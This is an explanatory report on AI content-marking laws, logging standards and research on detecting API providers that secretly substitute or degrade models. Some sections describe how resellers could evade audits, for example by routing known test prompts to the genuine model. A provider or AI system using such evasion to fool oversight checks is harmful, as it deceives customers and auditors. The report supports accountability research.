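Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, prompted the recent spread of text watermarks. China, California and India also require marks on some AI output. These rules mainly require disclosure of whether content is artificial and, in most cases, whose system made it. California also requires the system's version, but none of the four requires a record of the computation used or of what a safety filter did.

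### Article 50 of the AI Act

Article 50 requires providers to make sure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, such as a chatbot. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on the audio, images, video and text their systems generate, and make that output detectable as artificial. Deployers have separate duties, such as putting visible labels on deepfakes and on unreviewed AI-written text about matters of public interest.

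The Act places the provider's duties on whoever supplies the AI system, even if another company runs the model. A bank that offers an assistant under its own name could therefore count as the assistant's provider. The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on Article 50 allow such a company to rely on the model developer's watermark, but the company must still be able to show that the watermark complies.

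The guidelines exempt much AI output from marking, including source code and its comments, very short outputs such as captions, and messages between machines that no person will read. They also exempt a model's reasoning and an agent's actions, such as web requests. They count spelling corrections and translations as standard editing, which needs no mark. Anthropic's watermark goes further than the guidelines require because it also marks translations.

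These exclusions make sense for a law meant to help people tell artificial content from human work. But someone investigating why an agent went wrong would want to trace the excluded tool calls and messages between systems.

The guidelines place an extra obligation on agents, which must tell the people they deal with that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. At key steps, such as authorising an action, they must also identify themselves as AI to the person instructing them. The Commission suggests that credentials in the EU's digital identity wallets could verify an agent's identity and authority. This is close to the "identity binding" that researchers proposed in 2025.

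The Commission chose not to require providers to keep a full history of where content came from and how it changed. The marking duty concerns how content was made, not who made it, and the guidelines say providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. A request ID that led back to a customer's account would probably be hard to reconcile with that advice.

### What the Code of Practice adds

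Article 50 does not specify a marking technique. In the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues set out measures that providers can follow to show they comply. The Commission published the code on 10 June 2026.

The code generally requires audio, images and video to carry both an imperceptible watermark and digitally signed, time-stamped metadata that records whether AI generated or altered the content.

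Text in a PDF, a Word document or a web page needs both signed metadata and a watermark. Text in a chat window, which can't hold metadata, needs only a watermark, or no mark at all if it is shorter than 200 tokens. Under the code, a 100-word answer from the bank's assistant would need no mark in the chat window, but would need signed metadata if the assistant exported it as a PDF letter.

Signatories to the code "will" carry out its compulsory measures, are "encouraged" to carry out some voluntary ones, and "may" carry out others. They are encouraged to include the names of the system and the company, and the time of creation. They "may" include the model's identifier and version number, so the information that would matter most to someone trying to reproduce an answer is in the weakest category. The code's measures for providers don't mention a request ID, the amount of computation or the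 status of a safety filter.

The compulsory time-stamp partly makes up for this by showing when the software signed the metadata. For a new image, that should be close to when the system made it. An investigator could compare the signing time with the provider's changelog, if the provider publishes one and the metadata or signature identifies the provider.

Fingerprinting and logging are optional, and neither is enough alone. A provider that logs output must log only the output, let users control what is kept and for how long, and delete entries once they have served their purpose. Bontcheva and colleagues add that logging output creates no general commitment to keep prompts. The log could confirm that a system wrote a passage but might not contain the prompt that led to it.

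Signatories must also provide a free way to detect their marks. They may limit the detector for chat text to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because text watermarks are less reliable. Anthropic and OpenAI apply this restriction. Anyone who uses a detector must be able to download a signed result with a hash of the content, an identifier for the detector and the time of the check. This signed result has more compulsory fields than the mark on the content.

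The code requires providers to measure their error rates and to test their marks against compression, screenshots, paraphrasing and deliberate attacks. It sets no maximum error rate, and until recognised benchmarks exist, providers can use their own. A text watermark that mostly disappears after heavy editing, as OpenAI's does, would not automatically breach the code. Setting no maximum is probably realistic given current technology, but it leaves regulators without a clear threshold for when a weak mark becomes unlawful.

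The code also does little about the loss of metadata on social media. Signatories must try to keep existing metadata when someone feeds marked content into their AI systems, and their terms of use must forbid people from deliberately removing it. But the code only encourages signatories to preserve metadata on the platforms they run, where earlier tests found many of the failures.

IPTC (2026) points out that although the code names no metadata standard, only C2PA's format meets its criteria. Watermarks have no equivalent, so a fact-checker may have to try one company's detector after another. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to fix this. They could build a common way to query each other's detectors, mark content with a public "signpost" to the right detector, or run a shared detector.

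### Deadlines, signatories and enforcement

Companies had little time to prepare. The European Commission approved the text of its guidelines on 20 July, thirteen days before Article 50 applied, and left formal adoption until translations were ready (*Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026).

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the law, entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). It gives providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty (Council of the EU, 2026). The extension does not cover the duty to tell people that they are talking to AI. Providers do not have to mark content that their systems generated before 2 August.

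By 18 November, the European Commission (2026) had listed 266 signatories to the code, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of these, 103 had signed the provider section and 219 the deployer section, so 56 had signed both. The provider section's signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Amazon, Apple, Midjourney and xAI are not on the list.

A company that hasn't signed the code can still comply with Article 50, but it must show this another way. The European Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their measures with the code's, and warns that these companies may receive more requests for information. Signatories can expect regulators to focus on whether they have kept their commitments.

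National authorities enforce most of Article 50. The EU's AI Office supervises most systems whose provider, or another company in its group, also developed the underlying model. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. When the AI Office finds a breach, it must publish the company's name and any penalty.

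The signature counts are the clearest figures so far, but they measure promises and don't show how much output has a working mark. Repeating Indicator's March 2026 experiment would be a better test, now that the deadline for older systems has passed. Meta would be a particularly useful case because its generator did not appear to attach content credentials in March, and the company has since signed a code that requires signed metadata.

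### China: a provider code and a content number

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025, eleven months before Article 50. They require an explicit label that people can notice and an implicit label in the file's metadata. The implicit label must include a statement that the content is AI-generated, the service provider's name or code, and a content number. The Measures encourage watermarks but do not require them.

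China's mandatory standard GB 45438-2025 sets the format of the metadata. A field called "AIGC" has entries for the producer and its content number, and matching entries for the platform that distributes the file, so one file can have an identifier from each company. The standard also reserves space for data that protects the label's integrity, but providers can choose whether to use it. The EU code, by contrast, requires a signature.

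China's rules are stricter on platforms, which must check the metadata of files that users upload. If the metadata shows that a file is AI-generated, the platform must label it AI-generated. If there is no such metadata but the user declares the file AI-generated, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither such metadata nor a declaration but the platform finds signs of AI, it labels the file as suspected AI content.

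An investigator could use the content number to ask the provider about a particular item. But the Measures do not require providers to link the number to a record of the model version or settings. They do require a provider to keep related logs for at least six months when a user asks for content without the explicit label.

### California: the system's version as well

California's AI Transparency Act comes closest to requiring a per-request record. The state passed it in 2024 as Senate Bill 942 and amended it in October 2025 with Assembly Bill 853, which delayed the provider duties from 1 January to 2 August 2026. The Act applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users and are publicly accessible in California.

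These companies must include a "latent" disclosure, one that people don't see, in the images, video and audio their systems create or alter. It must convey four facts:

- the provider's name
- the name and version number of the AI system
- the time and date of creation or alteration
- a unique identifier

The duty applies only as far as it is technically feasible and reasonable. The file can link to a permanent web page with the facts instead of containing them. The version number identifies the system, not the model, so a provider that replaced the model behind an image tool might not have to change the number.

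Providers must offer a free detection tool that shows this information without revealing personal data. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. From 1 January 2027, the amended Act will also forbid large online platforms from knowingly removing provenance data that follows widely adopted standards, as far as technically feasible. The EU code encourages preserving such data but does not require it.

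### India: an identifier for the service

India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026, effective 20 February. The changes cover synthetic audio, images and video that look or sound real. A service that lets people create such content must label it prominently. It must also embed permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism, with a unique identifier, to show which service made or altered the content. As in California, the provenance requirement applies only as far as is technically feasible.

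Large social media platforms must ask users whether their uploads are synthetic and take technical steps to check the answers. A platform that knowingly allows breaches risks losing its protection from liability for what users post.

### How the requirements compare

The table covers facts attached to the content in machine-readable form. It omits visible labels and the logs that companies must keep under other laws, including separate articles of the AI Act.

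| Fact | EU: Article 50 | EU: Code of Practice | China | California | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider identity | Not required | Name encouraged | Name or code required | Name required | Must identify the service used |
| Model name or version | Not required | System name encouraged; model version optional | Not required | System name and version required | Not required |
| Time | Not required | Time of signing required; time of creation encouraged | Not required | Required | Not required |
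| Unique content ID | Not required | Not mentioned | Required | Required | Not required; the identifier is for the service |
| Compute | Not required | Not mentioned | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Filter status | Not required | Not mentioned | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The unique ID is the most promising of these fields for oversight because it could connect a published file to everything else the provider knows about the request. China and California require one, while India's identifier only has to show which service made or altered the content. The EU's more cautious approach protects users' privacy better but makes a marked file harder to trace.

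None of these rules would help the bank's customer much, because the wrong answer they received was a short piece of text. California's and India's rules do not cover text. The EU code exempts an answer that short, and China's implicit label is attached to a file, so it would be lost when someone copied the text out of the chat. The customer would still depend on records kept by the bank or its provider to find out which model version gave the answer.

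## What do logging standards and laws require to be kept?

Starting in December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require companies to keep logs, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. The bank's assistant, which answers questions about transfers, probably isn't high-risk. The main technical standards for logging are unfinished, voluntary or both. For most AI services, how much of a request's history is kept therefore depends largely on the software, policies and contracts of the companies involved.

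### The AI Act's three logging articles

The first article covers what a high-risk system must be able to record. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the system must allow automatic logging throughout its lifetime, including events that help to:

- identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- monitor the system after it goes on the market
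- monitor how it operates in the deployer's hands

The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

Article 12 does not mention model versions, computation or safety filters. It arguably implies a version record, since a substantial modification is hard to identify without one.

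Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*; European Commission, *Article 26*). Other laws, particularly on data protection, can set a different period. Banks and other regulated financial institutions must keep these logs with the records that financial services law requires.

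The phrase "under its control" matters when several companies are involved. Suppose the bank builds a tool that assesses loan applicants, offers it under its own name, and sends each application to another company's model through an API. Under the Act, the bank would be both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system. The company that runs the model would be a supplier, so Article 19 would not require it to keep logs of the bank's requests. The bank could keep only what its software recorded and what the API returned.

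Article 25 partly fills this gap. It requires the bank and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the bank needs to comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine. The bank could use the agreement to ask for the exact model version behind each answer and a minimum retention period, but the Act does not specify either.

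Logs are also of little use if nobody can find them. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often lack proof that the policies cover the relevant AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the records.

None of the three logging articles gives the loan applicant a right to see the log. Article 26 requires deployers to cooperate with the authorities and to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. The Digital Omnibus lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must ask the provider or deployer for it where necessary. An applicant who suspects discrimination might therefore do better to complain to such a body than to ask the bank for its logs.

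### When the duties apply

The logging duties would have applied to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved the dates. It left the wording of the three articles unchanged.

| System | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
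| Older systems intended for public authorities | Compliance required by 2 August 2030 |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

The last row creates a large exception. If a company started selling a hiring tool to private employers in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design, the Act would not require anyone to keep logs for it. Replacing the model inside the tool might count as a significant change, but without a log of model versions, a regulator could struggle to show that the company had replaced it.

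The EU gave the late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Companies would otherwise have had to comply with Article 12 before anyone had agreed on what a suitable log contains.

### Which chatbots fall outside

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product or because its use is listed in Annex III. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the Annex III areas. Deciding which customers can have a loan obviously fits under credit assessment, but answering customers' questions about transfers doesn't obviously fit any of these areas.

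General-purpose services are harder to classify because people use them for almost anything. The law firm DLA Piper (2026), commenting on the Commission's draft guidelines, argues that the user of a tool such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, rather than its supplier, defines its intended purpose. On this reading, ChatGPT is not high-risk merely because an employer could use it to rank job applicants.

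This seems at odds with the Act's definition of intended purpose, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page gives as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The two views are compatible if the employer becomes the provider by putting the tool to a high-risk use, which is roughly how Article 25 works. The original provider must then cooperate and share information, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

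A general-purpose provider could put that prohibition in its terms of service. An employer who ignored it would take on the logging duties but have no right under this rule to the provider's help, and its log might contain little beyond its own copies of the requests and answers.

The draft guidelines also exclude some systems from the Annex III category on influencing elections. European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* quotes an exclusion for general-purpose systems with sufficient safeguards against being used this way, and gives a chatbot as an example. The safeguard would help keep the chatbot outside the logging rules, so those rules would not require a log of how often the safeguard worked.

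### What the two standards add

Two standards are supposed to supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for AI system logging, and EN 18229-1 is a European one that covers logging among other topics.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from the German electrical engineering association, summarises the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 clause by clause. Routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention can each trigger a log entry. Entries include times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. Error entries should also record the severity, any retries or fallbacks, whether the system notified the user, and how it recovered.

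The fallback entry is particularly relevant to the episodes of hidden model switching in 2025 and 2026, because it could record that one model had replaced another. But the draft treats fallbacks as part of error handling, so a provider might not regard a deliberate switch by a safety classifier or router as an error, and might leave it out of the log.

An annex to the draft contains a sample data structure, but the draft does not impose a fixed format. This makes the standard easier to apply to anything from a chatbot to a medical scanner. However, two companies could follow it and still produce logs that an investigator couldn't combine without extra work.

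EN 18229-1 relates logging more directly to the Act. It covers how to use risk management to choose which events to log, what providers need for monitoring after release, what deployers need, and what the instructions should explain. It also has provisions for remote biometric identification.

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains how the international and European standards fit together. The international standard supplies the technical content, and the European one refers to it and maps its own clauses to the Act's requirements. Once the European standard is officially recognised, authorities will presume that a company following it complies with the requirements it covers. This division follows a 1991 agreement between the international and European standards bodies to avoid developing the same standard twice.

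Neither standard was final in June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft. Voting on the previous draft ended on 10 February, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). EN 18229-1 was at the earlier enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment and vote. Later listings conflict on whether the international text is finished. The *Artificial intelligence* page of DIN, the German standards body, refers to "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", which suggests that it is, but still marks the European version as a final draft. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* entry still lists the international text as a final draft. Neither page is dated, and neither confirms publication.

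Even a complete technical log might not be enough for systems that people and AI operate together. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible, or from oversight that nobody exercised. A log of inputs, outputs and model versions would not record these problems. For example, if a loan officer approved every recommendation within two seconds, the model's entries could look normal even though the human check had failed. The paper proposes a minimum record of the interaction itself.

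### One question in OpenTelemetry

The monitoring standard OpenTelemetry already gives software engineers a more concrete format. It records each operation as a "span" and groups the spans for one task into a "trace". Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the fields for calls to AI models.

Suppose the customer asks whether the bank can reverse a transfer. The model first requests the current rules, the bank's software looks them up, and the model then writes an answer. The trace could contain these three spans, with invented values:

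| Field | First model call | Tool call | Second model call | Status of the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | chat | execute_tool | chat | Required |
| Requested model | gpt-5.5 | n/a | gpt-5.5 | Required if available |
| Responding model | gpt-5.5-2026-04-23 | n/a | gpt-5.5-2026-04-23 | Recommended |
| Input tokens | 620 | n/a | 910 | Recommended |
| Output tokens | 25 | n/a | 140 | Recommended |
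| Tool name | n/a | get_transfer_rules | n/a | Recommended |
| Finish reason | Tool requested | n/a | Normal stop | Recommended |
| Messages, tool arguments and tool results | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded | Opt-in |

An investigator could learn from this trace that the bank requested an alias and the request was served by a dated snapshot, that the assistant looked up the rules before it replied, and that the reply was not cut short. The second call has more input tokens because the model read the retrieved rules as well as the question.

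But the trace does not show the rules or what the assistant told the customer. OpenTelemetry advises against capturing instructions, questions or answers by default, because they are often sensitive and large. Developers can choose to record the text in the trace, or store it elsewhere and put a reference in the trace. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for live systems that handle sensitive data or large volumes. This seems best for the bank, which could give engineers the technical fields and restrict access to customers' conversations. The conventions do not yet define a common way to write the reference to the stored text.

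For a model call, the conventions always require only the operation and the provider's name. Most of the useful fields are optional, so a trace can follow the conventions without including the name of the model that answered or a token count. The provider's name can also be wrong. Many companies offer services that work with OpenAI's software, so monitoring tools may record "openai" when a different company's model responded.

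The conventions require the responding-model field to contain the exact name of the model used. But if the provider's response gives an alias, the trace will contain that alias, as with health records. The general list of fields for a model call also has no dedicated entry for a safety filter's action, a fallback or the effort setting.

A missing span is also hard to interpret. Automatic monitoring does not cover every tool, so developers may have to add some tool calls to the trace themselves. Many organisations also keep only a sample of their traces to save money. If the bank kept one trace in ten, chosen at random, there would be a 90 percent chance that it had no trace of the wrong answer the customer received. Sampling works for measuring average response times but not for investigating individual complaints.

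The conventions still had "development" status in April 2026. OpenTelemetry says older monitoring tools should keep using their current version of the conventions unless someone opts in to the new one, so that existing systems don't break. Two departments of the same bank could therefore record the same facts under different field names.

### Recording the decisions as well as the requests

A trace records what happened when a customer asked a question, but a bad answer may result from a decision someone made weeks earlier. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes keeping both kinds of event in one chronological record.

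One of their scenarios closely resembles the bank's problem. A bank's chatbot gives a customer mortgage advice, and months later the bank's underwriters find the recommended product unsuitable. Investigators need to know which model version was live, which prompt template it used, and who approved it. In many organisations these facts are scattered across deployment logs, configuration files and emails.

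The proposed trail records each event's time, actor and type, along with identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. Technical events include training runs, prompt changes and guardrail interventions. Human decisions, such as approving a model's release or temporarily waiving a safety rule, have their own entries, which give the reason and the person responsible. Each entry contains a hash that links it to the previous one, so that later changes are detectable.

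Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source Python library to show that this could work. One component records training and evaluation, and another records requests to a live service. A command-line tool prompts staff for the details of approvals and waivers. A checking program goes through the whole log and reports the first entry whose hash doesn't match.

For each live request, the library records the time taken, hashes of the request and response, and optionally a short preview of the text. This protects privacy better than storing the conversation. If the customer had saved an exact copy of the response, the bank could hash it and look for a match, but nobody could reconstruct a lost response from its hash.

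The library is a proof of concept. Ojewale and colleagues demonstrated it on examples and described how the trail would help in two imagined cases, but they did not measure its running costs or test whether it helped investigators find faults faster. They argue that it is easy to adopt because developers can add some components with a few lines of code, but persuading managers to write honest reasons for their approvals may be much harder. Ojewale and colleagues also acknowledge that busy systems could generate millions of entries, and that a sequence of events does not prove one caused another.

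### What deletion makes impossible

Retention periods matter because problems are often discovered late. Suppose a change to the assistant on 1 March causes wrong answers about transfers, and the bank discovers the problem on 1 July. If its provider deletes logs after 30 days, the records from March, April and May will be gone, about three-quarters of the affected period. Keeping logs for six months would preserve the records for the whole period.

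The AI Act's six-month minimum would not help here, because the assistant is probably not high-risk. Even for high-risk systems, six months may be too short for a rejected job applicant who suspects discrimination only after talking with others a year later. Draft ISO/IEC 24970 adds no general minimum and reserves long-term storage for logs that companies need for regulatory or legal purposes.

Some customers, including some of OpenAI's, have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider does not keep their requests and answers. This can suit a hospital or law firm that doesn't want confidential text on another company's servers. But the provider then has no stored conversation to match to a response ID, so the customer's own log might be the only record. These customers have more reason than most to save the full response when it arrives, including the model name and any fallback entries.

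Under zero retention, a provider that discovered a flaw in a safety filter also could not search past conversations to see who had exploited it. The provider would have to rely on checks made at the time of each request, or on any metadata the contract let it keep.

Deleting the text and deleting the metadata have different effects on an investigation:

| What survives | What an investigator can establish | What remains unknown |
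|---|---|---|
| Text and metadata | What the customer asked, what the assistant answered and which version was recorded | Why the model gave that answer |
| Metadata only | The recorded version, the time and any logged tool calls | Whether the answer was wrong |
| Metadata and a hash of the answer | Also whether a complete copy is genuine | What the answer said, if nobody kept a copy |
| The customer's screenshot only | What the customer says the assistant wrote | Whether the screenshot is genuine and which version answered |

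With only a dated screenshot, the bank might still use the provider's changelog to narrow down the version, but it could not find out how many other customers had received the same wrong answer. That may be the most serious loss, because the bank would not know whom to warn.

Asking the model the same question again is a poor substitute for a log. The model's wording may vary by chance, and the bank may have changed its instructions or the documents the assistant consults. The original model may also have been retired. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page, for instance, says only that the company will not retire that model before 9 June 2027, a year after its release. An investigator who wants to repeat a test therefore needs access to the original model as well as the log.

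## How often is the stated model not the one that answered?

Nobody knows how often a model other than the stated one answers across the market. Researchers have tested small groups of services, and in one group nearly half of the models on sale failed an identity check. Almost all of the evidence concerns resellers and companies that host other developers' open models, not the developers of the leading closed models.

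The model field is only a claim, because the server that sends the response also fills in the field. If the bank bought its access through a reseller, the reseller's software could send the customer's question to a cheap model and return the name of an expensive one. (A safety fallback is different if the response names the replacement, as Anthropic's does.)

Asking the model for its name doesn't help much. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) reports that Microsoft's Phi-3-mini claimed to be GPT-4. A host can also instruct a model to give a false name. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), three models identified themselves correctly much less often when instructed to say they were Meta's Llama. The bank would have to identify the model from its answers to other questions.

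### How the outside tests work

One approach is to ask the suspect API and a trusted copy of the model the same questions many times, then check whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure how similar two answers are by counting the positions where they have the same character. They then calculate:

distance = similarity within the trusted set + similarity within the API set − 2 × similarity between the sets

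Suppose two trusted answers match at 60 positions on average, and so do two API answers, but a trusted answer and an API answer match at only 45. The distance is 60 + 60 − 2 × 45 = 30. If the same model wrote both sets, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. To find out whether 30 could be due to chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the distance each time.

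In simulations, this test detected a median of 77.4 percent of altered models at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, using 25 prompts and about ten answers to each. The alterations included watermarks and quantisation, which means storing the weights at lower precision. The test doesn't show what caused a difference, and the cause can be trivial. In one later experiment, it flagged one host of the Mistral model every time because the host left out the space at the start of each answer.

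That experiment comes from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which proposes an alternative. The auditor sends 100 ordinary user prompts to the API, once each, and runs every prompt 100 times on a trusted local copy of the model. The auditor then uses the local copy to score each answer by how improbable its words are, and ranks the API's answer to each prompt among the local ones. If the API runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so its positions over 100 prompts should spread out evenly. If they bunch together, something differs between the API and the local copy.

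A provider would find this test harder to detect, because the prompts look like normal traffic and none is repeated. But the auditor needs the model's weights, so the test can't be used on GPT or Claude. It also misses most 8-bit quantisation, a mild form that roughly halves the memory a model needs. Averaged over every possible share of substituted requests, the test detected 4-bit versions of three small models 39 to 64 percent of the time, but 8-bit versions only 5 to 13 percent of the time. Chance alone would give about 5 percent.

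Fingerprinting is meant to identify a model from its answers. Pasquini and colleagues chose prompts whose answers vary a lot between models but little when a developer changes a model's instructions or settings. They trained a classifier on the answers, and with eight queries it identified 42 model versions with over 95 percent accuracy. *KBF* (2026) instead uses questions near the limit of a model's knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions in its test and raised no false alarms on 16 controls with no substitution.

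A good fingerprint stays the same when the settings change, so it's a poor way to detect that a host has quantised the model. Eight queries can also miss occasional substitution. If a reseller swaps the model on 5 percent of requests, there is a 66 percent chance that all eight answers come from the stated model.

None of these tests can show which model gave the bank's customer the wrong answer on Tuesday. They look for patterns across many answers and don't replay a particular answer with the same random seed. *DiFR* (2025) notes this limitation for the first two. The bank could learn that its supplier was unreliable that week but would still need a trustworthy record for the individual request.

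### Small changes and occasional swaps

Cai and colleagues tested how well outside checks can detect a model swap when the provider tries to hide it. They trained classifiers to distinguish four models from their 8-bit versions, using 10,000 answers from each version, and the classifiers did no better than chance. Standard benchmarks also barely distinguished the versions. Llama 3 70B scored 78.17 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its 8-bit version scored 77.84 percent.

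A buyer might reasonably not care about a change this small, but a safety evaluation of the original model would not strictly cover the quantised version. Cai and colleagues warn that quantisation might affect safety in ways benchmark scores don't reveal.

Occasional substitution is harder to dismiss, because an affected customer gets the whole answer from the wrong model. Cai and colleagues applied model equality testing to mixtures of answers from original and 8-bit models. When 20 percent of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the test flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag a provider that used only the original. A provider could also evade detection by recognising well-known test questions and sending only those to the stated model.

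Log probabilities, which measure how likely each token was under the model, give a much stronger signal, but the auditor again needs a copy of the model. Cai and colleagues also found that in March 2025 four of the eleven providers they surveyed did not return log probabilities. They concluded that no software test could reliably catch a determined provider, and suggested hardware attestation instead.

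Newer tests do better when the substitute is a clearly different model. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) ask for random numbers and strings, because each model's "random" output has its own patterns. When 30 percent of requests went to a substitute, their test detected the swap 85 percent of the time on average, using 80 queries. This average covers 218 of 272 pairs of models and excludes the other 54, many of them close relatives, as too hard to tell apart.

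Honest hosts cause a different problem because they run the same model with different sampling settings, penalties for repeated words and standing instructions, often without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, recalibrated the two older tests to tolerate these differences. With 200 requests and a substitute answering 10 percent of them, neither recalibrated test detected the substitute.

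Its own method first corrects for any overall shift in the answers and then counts the outliers, because a host's settings shift all the answers together, while a substitute adds a few odd ones. With the same 200 requests, this caught 10 percent substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 trials with different substitutes and settings. It did worst on an older release of the same model, which it missed completely in one trial, even with 400 requests.

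The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent on 26 endpoints (each one model on one service) that *API-TAIL* treated as honest. It based that label on the hosts' own descriptions and a short check of their settings, so nobody had confirmed which model was running. Without its tolerance for different settings, the method would have flagged a model's own developer for substitution, because the developer's service penalised repetition.

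### The shadow API audit

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited "shadow APIs", their term for services that resell access to closed models without documenting where they send the requests. These services often sell in countries where the developer doesn't offer access. The researchers searched the code behind academic papers and found 17 such services in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals with no clear public identity ran 15 of the 17.

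They then tested three popular services, labelled A, E and H, between September and December 2025. Each sold the same eight models, for a total of 24 endpoints. Eleven of them (45.83 percent) failed a fingerprint check based on LLMmap. Another three matched the right model but were unusually far from its official fingerprint.

| Model sold | Closest fingerprint | Service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | A, E |
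| GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-7B | H |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | A |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | H |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | A, E |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | A, H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B | H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | A |

Some of these results look like a cheap model sold as an expensive one, but not all. A reseller would hardly save money by answering requests for GPT-5 mini with GPT-5, so that result may well be a confusion between closely related models. The two endpoints matched to GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a competition mathematics test, which is odd for a small open model. Their answers were also far from the official GPT-5 fingerprint. It is safer to conclude that something differed from GPT-5 and that GLM-4-9B was the nearest entry in the library.

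The researchers estimated the error rates of these checks by running them on six endpoints whose real models they knew. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest cases and missed 5 percent of substitutions. Model equality testing wrongly flagged 4.67 percent and missed 18.67 percent. These rates are reassuring, but the six endpoints did not include GPT-5 mini or GPT-4o mini.

The largest fall in quality came from a model that passed the fingerprint check on all three shadow APIs. The official Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 percent of the medical licensing questions in MedQA correctly, but the shadow APIs averaged about 37 percent. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the services may have run the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money. If so, a trustworthy effort setting or reasoning-token count would have been more useful to a customer than the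 correct model name.

A lower score, a slower reply or a failed equality test shows that an endpoint doesn't reproduce the official one, but not why. The audit's researchers treat a result as evidence of substitution only when the fingerprint matches a specific other model, and even then they say the match supports the conclusion without proving it. They call a mismatch between the advertised model and the fingerprint a "deceptive model claim", whatever the seller intended.

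They also warn against applying the results to the other 14 services, because they chose the three for their popularity and range of models, not at random, and because resellers can change suppliers without notice. The 45.83 percent figure therefore applies only to 24 endpoints in late 2025, not to resellers in general.

In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) found a similarly wide spread. They sent the same 55 questions, five times each, through ten commercial gateways and used classifiers to identify the model behind each answer. The classifiers recognised 97 percent of the official GPT-5's answers. Nine gateways offered GPT-5. At five of them, between 89 and 97 percent of answers were recognised as GPT-5, while the other four had rates of 71, 48, 35 and 13 percent. A low rate could mean that the gateway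 substituted another model, but a gateway that altered the prompts might also confuse the classifier.

### Hosts of the same open model

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company can sell access to the model, and several often do. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues compared 31 endpoints for four Llama models with Meta's published weights and found that 11 of the endpoints differed. Some differences were large; Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The paper discloses that one of its authors, Liang, co-founded Together AI, a host that passed every test.

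More recent work also finds differences. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared hosts of one open model in pairs and could tell them apart in 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute this to quantisation and to differences in the low-level software that runs the model. *API-TAIL* reports that 10 of 36 endpoints for two current open models used very low precision, added their own instructions or ignored the caller's temperature setting, which controls how random the answers are.

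These results measure differences between hosts' outputs more than their quality. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between how much two hosts' outputs differed and the gap in their scores on a coding test. All of these hosts may also be naming the model correctly, so a useful record for an open model would include its precision and sampling settings as well as its name.

### Reasoning tokens that the customer can't see

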